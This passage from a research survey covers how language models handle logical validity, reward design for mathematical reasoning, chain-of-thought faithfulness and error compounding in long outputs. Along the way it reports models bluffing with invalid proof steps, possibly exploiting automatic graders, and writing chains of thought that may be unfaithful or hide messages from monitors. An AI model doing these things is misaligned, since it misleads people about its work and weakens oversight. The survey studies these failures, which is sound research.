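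To find out how the models represent validity, the researchers took the average internal state just before a model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid", which gave a vector pointing from "invalid" towards "valid". They made a second vector in the same way from a task in which the models labelled single statements as true or false. They then compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the two models they describe in most detail, the similarity between the validity and truth vectors was between about 0.5 and 0.64. The validity vector had a similarity of only −0.17 to 0.13 with vectors for two unrelated tasks, such as labelling requests as harmful or harmless.

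Adding or subtracting the truth vector in certain late layers could reverse most of a model's judgments about validity, and doing the same with the validity vector could reverse its judgments about truth. In every model except the smallest Qwen3, changing at least one layer this way reversed more than 75% of answers. In the smallest Qwen3, it reversed about half. Content effects also tended to be larger for models and prompts whose truth and validity vectors were more similar, with an increase of about 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

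The vectors may partly represent something more general, such as an intention to give a favourable answer, since "valid" and "true" are both words of approval. The harmless–harmful comparison makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers also calculated the vectors from the models' own answers, correct or not, so when a model wrongly calls believable arguments valid, its "validity" vector will contain some believability. This cannot fully explain the similarity between the two vectors, because they were about as similar after a chain of thought, when the models made few such mistakes.

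Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They took the average internal state during the validity task, subtracted the average state during the truth task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's state while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07 and hardly changed accuracy (81.6% to 82.2%). In Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.04. They picked the layer that gave the best results for each model, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

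They suggest that the models mix up truth and validity because most valid arguments in the training text have true premises. Models would then rarely see a valid argument for a false conclusion. This is untested, but it fits the earlier analysis of what helps a model predict text. If true statements tend to appear together, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds, tracking truth improves prediction. But if truth and validity nearly always go together in arguments, tracking validity separately adds little.

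### Statistical regularities and logical rules

The content effect illustrates Højer's description of a language model as a Markov kernel whose apparent logic is only statistical regularity. A model often changes its answer about whether a syllogism is valid when the subject changes from dogs to cats, although this does not affect validity. This means the model does not apply a stable semantics.

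The strongest reply is that a logical rule can produce a statistical regularity. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than 10⁴⁶⁹ possible contexts of 100 tokens, far too many to store a separate prediction for each. The network must therefore use a procedure that covers many contexts at once, and training may favour one that works like a rule. The Karel model seems to have learned a procedure that tracks the robot, at least approximately. It could not have simply looked up the answers, because it also had to write programs shorter than any in its training text.

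Højer acknowledges that the kernel description hides how the network's calculations are structured, and proposes studying this by training small transformers on data with a controlled logical structure.

Many models probably combine partial rules with cruder shortcuts, as the philosopher Ben Levinstein suggests in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*. The article also describes a model trained on records of New York taxi journeys. The model gave usable directions, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from its internal states included nonexistent flyovers and connections. It sometimes gave impossible routes when a request involved road closures or diversions.

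### Representing validity and using it

A model can represent validity and still write invalid arguments. It is trained to predict what people write, so it may use its representation of validity to predict their mistakes. In the earlier homework forum example, the best predictor would write the invalid step 55% of the time even if it could identify the valid step every time.

A model may also fail to use information that a probe can find. In the second half of the Karel model's training, probe accuracy rose closely in line with the share of correct programs. This suggests that the model used what it represented, but Jin and Rinard did not change its internal states to see whether it would write different programs. Bertolazzi and colleagues did change internal states, which is stronger evidence, but their models only had to judge arguments. To write an argument, a model must find the next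 step as well as recognise whether it is valid.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that a model's performance can improve without a clearer separation between truth and validity. A chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect in most models, but across all ten, the similarity between the truth and validity vectors did not change significantly. The written steps apparently helped the models reach better verdicts despite the overlap. The researchers did not study how, because they examined only the internal state just before the final answer.

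Factual questions give a more direct example of a model failing to use information it has. According to Communications of the ACM, Hadas Orgad and colleagues could sometimes use a probe to recover the right answer from a model's internal state when the model lacked confidence in its answer. The useful signals varied with how the model encoded its knowledge, so a single probe is unlikely to detect every kind of error.

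## Correct answers reached through invalid steps

Pretraining rewards a model for producing common reasoning steps, whether or not they are valid. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes this, because a fallacy that leads to a wrong answer lowers the reward, however common it is. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, an invalid step that happens to lead to the right one is not penalized.

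### What an outcome reward reinforces

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem. Six reach the right answer, but two of those six contain an invalid step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, gives each solution a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then subtracts the group's average reward, 0.6, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.49, to get an advantage of +0.82 for every right answer and −1.22 for every wrong one. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable, so it reinforces the two flawed solutions as much as the four valid ones.

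*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) argues that valid reasoning should still become more common during training, because it reaches the right answer more often. Suppose five of the ten solutions are valid throughout, and one of these fails only because the model miscopied its answer. The other five each contain an invalid step, but two of them reach the right answer. The average advantage is then +0.41 for the valid solutions and −0.41 for the invalid ones.

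In general, let p be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, α the probability that such a solution has the right answer, β the same probability for flawed solutions, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With a large group, the average advantages are

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning

On average, an outcome reward reinforces valid reasoning and discourages invalid reasoning whenever valid reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer. Wen and colleagues accept that this condition can fail, for instance when a bias from pretraining produces right answers. A more common problem may be that the two probabilities are nearly equal. Dividing both sides of an equation by x without checking that x isn't zero is invalid, but it gives the right answer most of the time, so an outcome reward does little to discourage it.

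To test the argument, Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with an outcome reward. Earlier researchers had found that, given enough attempts at each problem, the base model finds at least one right answer about as often as the trained one. Some concluded that the training only makes existing solutions more probable. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct, according to repeated checks by another model. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on two recent years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Its lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on another that included many physics problems.

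In their own training run, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the start. But after 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, and a substantial share of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. An outcome reward can do little to correct these flaws, because when all ten solutions to a problem have the right answer, each has an advantage of zero.

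*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how the same kind of training affects a model's internals. It concludes that arithmetic improves because the model's final output probabilities change, while its internal representations of reasoning errors stay much the same. This does not contradict Wen and colleagues, since a model could write fewer invalid steps without getting better at representing them.

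### Right answers and strict proofs

Simple logic puzzles let researchers check a model's reasoning steps automatically. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA, a program that generates such puzzles from a formal description of an imaginary world. For example, a model might be told that Sally is a lepidopteran and that lepidopterans are not hot, then asked whether Sally is hot. Longer puzzles chain several such rules. Saparov and He translated the models' written reasoning into symbolic proofs and found that GPT-3 and InstructGPT usually made correct individual deductions but had trouble planning a proof when several valid steps were available, so a model can fail to reach the answer without making an invalid step.

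*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) reports that Saparov and He found only a weak correlation between right answers and perfect proofs. The correlation was much stronger when proofs were judged by more lenient standards, such as allowing skipped steps.

McGinness and Baumgartner used harder puzzles, which contained false statements about the real world and irrelevant facts. *Steamroller Problems* (2024) reported a low correlation between correct reasoning and correct answers in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. The 2025 study added GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B and found a positive correlation. GPT-4's results may help explain the low correlation in the 2024 paper. Without special instructions, the model usually replied only "true" or "false", and it was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The automatic check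 looked for the required steps in a response but did not test whether any additional steps were valid.

Competition mathematics is a harder test because a model cannot reach most answers by choosing between true and false. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Mang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with an outcome reward. Four annotators then examined solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning and sorted the flaws into six types.

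| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a result for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes confused working, then suddenly the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
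| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Miracle steps suggest that the model got the answer from somewhere other than its written reasoning. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 leading candidate answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The researchers think the model probably memorised some of these answers during pretraining, but note that the evidence is only correlational.

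Larger models also attempted 32 problems where every right answer from a smaller model had rested on flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These problems were selected because they invite flawed solutions, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

### Rewarding the steps

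A process reward depends on the quality of the steps, so it can differ between two solutions with the same answer. Some process rewards score each step separately. Others give the whole solution a single score, using a rubric that lists what a correct argument must establish.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem and trained a smaller model to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. They then repeated the training of Qwen3-4B-Base with this score instead of the outcome reward. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected conditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer, more detailed solutions create more opportunities for small mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the final results,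 but a comparison with human experts found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from learning from a stronger model.

Rewarding only the reasoning steps can make solutions wordy. In tests on small models, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that a pure process reward led to solutions whose length differed from the reference solutions by 6.49 steps on average. With a pure outcome reward, the difference was 3.64 steps, but the steps matched the reference reasoning less well. A reward that was 90% process and 10% outcome produced the best score for logically well-formed reasoning, 0.60.

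For many theorems, there is no final answer to check, so a reward must depend on the proof itself. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, describe how they trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write proofs for problems like those in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model writes in ordinary language and does not use a proof checker. Training had two main stages:

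1. **Imitation.** The model learned from 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues deliberately kept incorrect proofs in this set, since these might still teach something about how to write a proof.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote 16 proofs for each problem. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded each proof from 0 to 7, and GRPO made the higher-scoring proofs more probable.

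Gemini 3 Pro wrote the grading schemes. One gives 1 point for a certain inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing and gaps that limit the total. Qu and colleagues call the score an outcome reward because the model receives only one for the finished proof. In this report's terms, it is a process reward because it depends on the steps.

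During reinforcement learning, the model also practised working in rounds, continuing from a summary of its earlier progress. The last row of the table shows its results when it could combine summaries of several attempts, using about 2 million tokens per problem. The first two benchmarks grade proofs, and the third checks only final answers.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
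|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With about 2 million tokens per problem | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

The starting model was much better at final answers than at proofs. A human evaluator found that its proofs often contained circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, and linked these flaws to its earlier training on final answers. Imitation then nearly doubled the IMO-ProofBench score while hardly changing the answer score. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench but about 12 points on ProofBench, so the rubric reward explains only part of the improvement in proofs. It also added 10 points on final answers, even though the model did not train on answer-only questions, which fits the idea that better reasoning leads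 to more correct answers.

Graders make mistakes, and a model can also learn to exploit them. The human evaluator checked a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear evidence of such exploitation. The automatic grader's scores were occasionally a little too high, and it and the human evaluator disagreed widely on one proof, which had an algebraic error and too many gaps.

### Why grading encourages guessing

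Ideally, a model that cannot find a valid argument would say so. Kalai and colleagues argue that common evaluations discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing is therefore the best strategy, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

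Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when c, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering therefore gains 0.5 points on average if the model has a 95% chance of being right, and loses 8 points on average if it has a 10% chance.

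Their argument is mainly about evaluations, but an outcome reward of 1 or 0 has the same structure, so it too favours guessing. A grade from 0 to 7 still favours guessing, because an admission of failure presumably earns nothing, while a doubtful proof may earn a few points and cannot score below zero. The threshold addresses only whether the answer is right. To discourage bluffing in a proof, a grader would have to apply the penalty to invalid steps.

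### Valid and faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is **faithful** if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, whether or not its steps are valid. A model might rely on a fallacy and write it down, which would make the chain of thought faithful but invalid. It might also recall an answer from its training text and then write a valid derivation of it, which would be unfaithful because the derivation didn't produce the answer.

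Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs only a valid proof, however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on the next problem, or to detect unsafe plans by reading its chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways the chain of thought can be unfaithful. A model may justify an answer after the fact, use the text to support computation that the text does not describe, or hide a message in it.

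One way to test for unfaithful reasoning is to cut a chain of thought short and see whether the answer changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did this after every token in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone, to test whether the reasoning was complete enough to follow. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry and matrix problems. The reasoning came to affect the answer less on 19 of them and became less complete on 17.

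A likely reason is that many of these tasks did not need written reasoning. Where both measures ended up very low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also raised both measures by first training the model on a few good examples of reasoning. Adding the measures to the reward raised them too, without reducing accuracy.

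Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual reasoning steps in eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the two effects. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the average effect was at most half a percentage point for nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the half of the steps with the lowest averages hardly reduced accuracy.

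These steps may still be valid and even useful to a reader. If a model has already found the answer, a correct check of it will have little effect. A model may also silently correct a changed number, in which case the test would underestimate how much the original step mattered.

Text with no content can also help a model. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought, but only with suitable training. With one mixture of training examples, the dots gave no benefit on longer versions of the task. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports modest gains in much larger models. On questions that required adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. This suggests that the extra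 tokens allowed more computation on the question, which a reader could not see in the filler.

### Training on irrelevant steps

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the steps in the training text need to be correct. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record, or trace, of how the search algorithm A* explored it, and the path A* found. A* always continues from the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. Because its rules are exact, a program could replay each trace and find any illegal step.

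For a second set of models, the researchers paired each maze with a correct trace for a different maze. They then trained all the models further with GRPO, rewarding only the final path. The table shows results on new mazes of the same type as in training. Trace validity is the share of correct paths that came with a fully valid trace.

| Mazes and training traces | Right paths before GRPO | Trace validity before | Right paths after GRPO | Trace validity after |
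|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| With loops, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| With loops, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained without any traces found only 10% of the paths in mazes without loops, so even irrelevant traces helped greatly. In another experiment, accuracy fell when a small share of the training traces were swapped, but rose again when a large share were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, gave largely similar results.

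Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports Kambhampati's explanation that the intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, making a suitable answer more likely to come up whatever the words mean. The maze results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the model learned to ignore the irrelevant trace and used the extra tokens for computation, as with the dots. Neither explanation shows that irrelevant text would work for a long proof, where later steps depend on results the model must establish first.

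The results for mazes with loops are also a problem for Wen and colleagues' argument. A valid trace leads to the right path by construction, so valid traces should have become more common. But the share of all attempts with both a right path and a valid trace, found by multiplying the two percentages in each pair, fell from about 46% to 39%. The theorem describes the average push on each type of solution, but in a real network all solutions share the same parameters, so reinforcing one type can also make another more probable. Kambhampati's group argues in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that there is little reason to expect valid traces from a reward that doesn't depend on their validity. The mazes without loops are a partial counterexample, since validity there stayed at about 98%.

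### Whether the results apply to current models

Many of these experiments used small models that anyone can download. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that such findings may not apply to the latest commercial models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed an earlier Apple study, which had found that reasoning models fail completely on some puzzles, as the result of a quirk in obsolete models. He said that models since GPT-5.5 don't have this problem.

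The reply is strongest against the maze experiments, which mostly used small models trained only on mazes. It is weaker against the evidence on steps with little effect, which includes results from a model with about a trillion parameters. In that study, larger models generally had fewer such steps, though the trend was uneven. GPT-5 also had the lowest rate of flawed reasoning on Mang and colleagues' difficult problems, which gives some reason to expect newer models to do better.

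Outsiders can't easily check whether a model reached a correct answer through invalid steps, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026, the company released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness in different ways. Mathematicians can more easily establish whether a published proof is valid, because they can check its steps without knowing how the model found them.

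## Errors and contradictions in long outputs

A longer proof takes more work to check and has more steps that could be wrong. Suppose that each step is right with probability p, that errors in different steps are independent, and that mistakes are never corrected later. The probability that all n steps are right is then pⁿ. With p = 96.37% and n = 100, that is about 2.5%.

The same formula is more encouraging when p is close to 1. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

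H = ln s / ln p

If errors are independent and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. This improvement of 0.9 percentage points would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real models don't meet these assumptions exactly. Some of the differences make long outputs more reliable than pⁿ, and others make them less reliable.

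### High token accuracy without valid proofs

In *SCOPE*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a model with 135 million parameters to write Lean proofs about numbers, such as polynomial inequalities. The model got 96.37% of the tokens right on 48 examples held out from its training data, but Lean rejected every proof the model wrote on a test of 218 problems.

The p in the formula should be the model's accuracy on numbers, not its token accuracy of 96.37%, because much of a Lean proof is standard wording that is easier to predict than the numbers. On an easier set of problems, a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer from the training data got 63% of the tokens right. In a separate set of 20 problems, the model reproduced each number correctly about 79% of the time, and a proof contained 14.9 numbers on average. With these values, the formula predicts that about 3% of proofs will pass,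 or fewer than one of the 20. One passed, which is consistent with the prediction, but 20 proofs are very little data. Most of the 218 test problems involved sums of squares, for which the model got only 9% of the numbers right, so its score of zero on that test is unsurprising.

Zhou and Li then gave the model less and less of the proof to write.

| What the model produced | Proofs accepted, out of 218 |
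|---|---|
| The whole proof | 0 |
| The whole proof, with a separate method for predicting numbers | 0 |
| The text of the proof, with a program supplying the numbers | 1 |
| Only a plan | 117 |
| Only a plan, with up-to-date results of earlier steps | 191 |

In the last two versions, the model chose a sequence of operations from a fixed list, a symbolic program did the arithmetic, and a compiler wrote the Lean proof from templates. All 101 failures in the first of these versions began at the last step of the plan. The model had to classify what was left after the earlier calculations, but it received a value that was one step out of date. Supplying the current value fixed most of the failures.

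The model had already chosen a completely correct plan for 117 problems when none of its written proofs passed. The compiler therefore used an ability the model already had and did not make it better at writing long proofs. The third row also complicates Zhou and Li's explanation that wrong numbers cause the failures. Only one more proof passed with correct numbers, so other parts of the text were probably wrong too.

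### How many steps matter

The formula should count only the steps that can spoil the result. To find out which numbers in a proof can do so, Zhou and Li took correct proofs from a pool of 2,617 and replaced numbers at random, at rates from 1% to 50%. They estimated that Lean would accept 55.8% of the results, slightly more than the 53.0% expected if every number had to be right. Changing a coefficient or an exponent always broke the proof. Changing certain positive multipliers did not break it, because one of Lean's automatic methods could prove the result anyway. This shows that most of the numbers mattered, but it does not show that a model's own errors are independent, because the researchers made each replacement independently.

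Ordinary prose probably has fewer critical points. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context. They propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a text has 1,000 tokens, 90 of them key, and the error rate is 1% for key tokens and 0.001% for the others, the whole text will be right about 40% of the time. If every token had an error rate of 1%, it would be right 0.004% of the time.

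Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k grows more slowly than the text, or even stops growing. They have not fitted the formula to data, and the suggestion seems doubtful for proofs. If every page of a proof adds steps that the conclusion depends on, k grows in proportion to the length, and reliability still falls exponentially, though more slowly.

### Errors that are not independent

Models with the same average error rate can differ in how many of their long outputs are flawless. Suppose a model writes proofs of 100 steps and gets 99% of its steps right. If its errors are independent, 37% of the proofs have no errors. If the errors are instead concentrated in a tenth of the proofs, with 10 wrong steps in each, 90% of the proofs have no errors.

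Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent formula fits poorly on repetitive tasks such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. They suggest that small inaccuracies build up in the model's attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that controls how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. The output goes wrong once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it simplifies to

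accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with independent errors when both give an accuracy of 50% at length 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84.1% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 70.7% | 93.8% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 15.9% |
| 400 | 6.3% | 4.2% |

As noise accumulates, accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops steeply. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has started to work differently.

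Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted most of the eight tasks well but failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because that model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted again. The researchers inferred the noise from the shape of the curves and did not observe it inside the models. A version in which the noise grows more slowly with length fits about as well but is harder to interpret.

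### Errors that lead to more errors

A model continues its own output, so one mistake may make further mistakes more likely, just as an invalid step is more likely on a homework forum than in edited lecture notes.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The researchers scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so they counted each mistake only once. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so p was not constant.

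To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, but their accuracy dropped as the share of errors rose. Larger models lost less accuracy as length increased, but they were no less affected by past errors.

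Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, so they seem to have avoided the errors rather than corrected them. Avoiding earlier errors is harder in a long proof, where later steps rely on earlier results.

Written reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete more than six. These are 2025 models, so the current limits are probably higher. The task is easier than a proof in one respect, because the numbers can be added in any order.

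A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a list of records and number each one, without written reasoning. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in its history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it, so each line was consistent with the previous one even though the count no longer matched the list. When Serval placed a reminder of the true count before every later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

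### How well models correct mistakes

If models reliably corrected their errors, long outputs could be much better than pⁿ suggests. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) compared how models respond to the same error in the user's message and in their own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy from the first case to the second. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's and 40% when it was the model's own would have a blind spot of 50%. The average was 64.5% for 14 models without special training in reasoning.

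Tsui traces this blind spot to the training data. In common collections of instructions and answers, the typical response contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Responses written by reasoning models contain dozens. A model that imitates ordinary answers is therefore unlikely to predict a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models were often able to correct their errors but didn't do so without the added word.

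Tests with planted errors may overstate models' ability to catch mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known how to fix the rest.

Reasoning models can often recover from a wrong step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine reasoning models partway through correct solutions. In one test, they added a wrong step and had the model continue from there eight times. In nearly all cases, most of the eight attempts reached the right answer, though the smallest model did less well and early interruptions did more damage. The wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer on average for eight of the models and 390% longer for the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

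Expressing doubt seems to help models avoid mistakes. Models usually expressed doubt more often just after an interruption. When the researchers paraphrased the earlier reasoning in a more confident style without changing its content, the models expressed less doubt and made more mistakes.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion with some of the same models. When they began the models' reasoning with text from elsewhere, such as a complete solution with a wrong answer, accuracy fell sharply. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from a short passage about an unrelated question.

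The difference probably comes from what the researchers inserted. Von Recum and colleagues added one bad step to a solution that was otherwise going well, and used only problems that all the models could solve. Yang and colleagues replaced the start of the reasoning with a whole line of thought that led in the wrong direction. Models seem better at repairing a local slip than at abandoning a mistaken approach. A false lemma near the beginning of a proof is more like a mistaken approach. In all three studies, the researchers judged success by the final answer, so the results do not establish that the reasoning after a correction was valid.

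### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Apple study that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck dismissed is the best-known experiment on this subject. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
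- **Checker Jumping.** Swap the red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space.
- **River Crossing.** Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Around that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. On Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method.

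Compounding errors don't fully explain these failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If every move had the same independent chance of error, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. The model also solved the 31-move, five-disk puzzle almost perfectly but failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

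Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised two main objections to the Apple researchers' tests. First, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the researchers counted such cases as failures. Second, Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers, and models sometimes stopped with a remark about keeping the list from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the 15-disk solution, several models usually got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

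The first objection is decisive for the cases it covers, but the second explains less. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to write out a solution for 12 disks, and he accepts that most models failed before nine. He attributes this to the models stopping before they reached the limit, but that cannot explain illegal moves in the middle of a solution.

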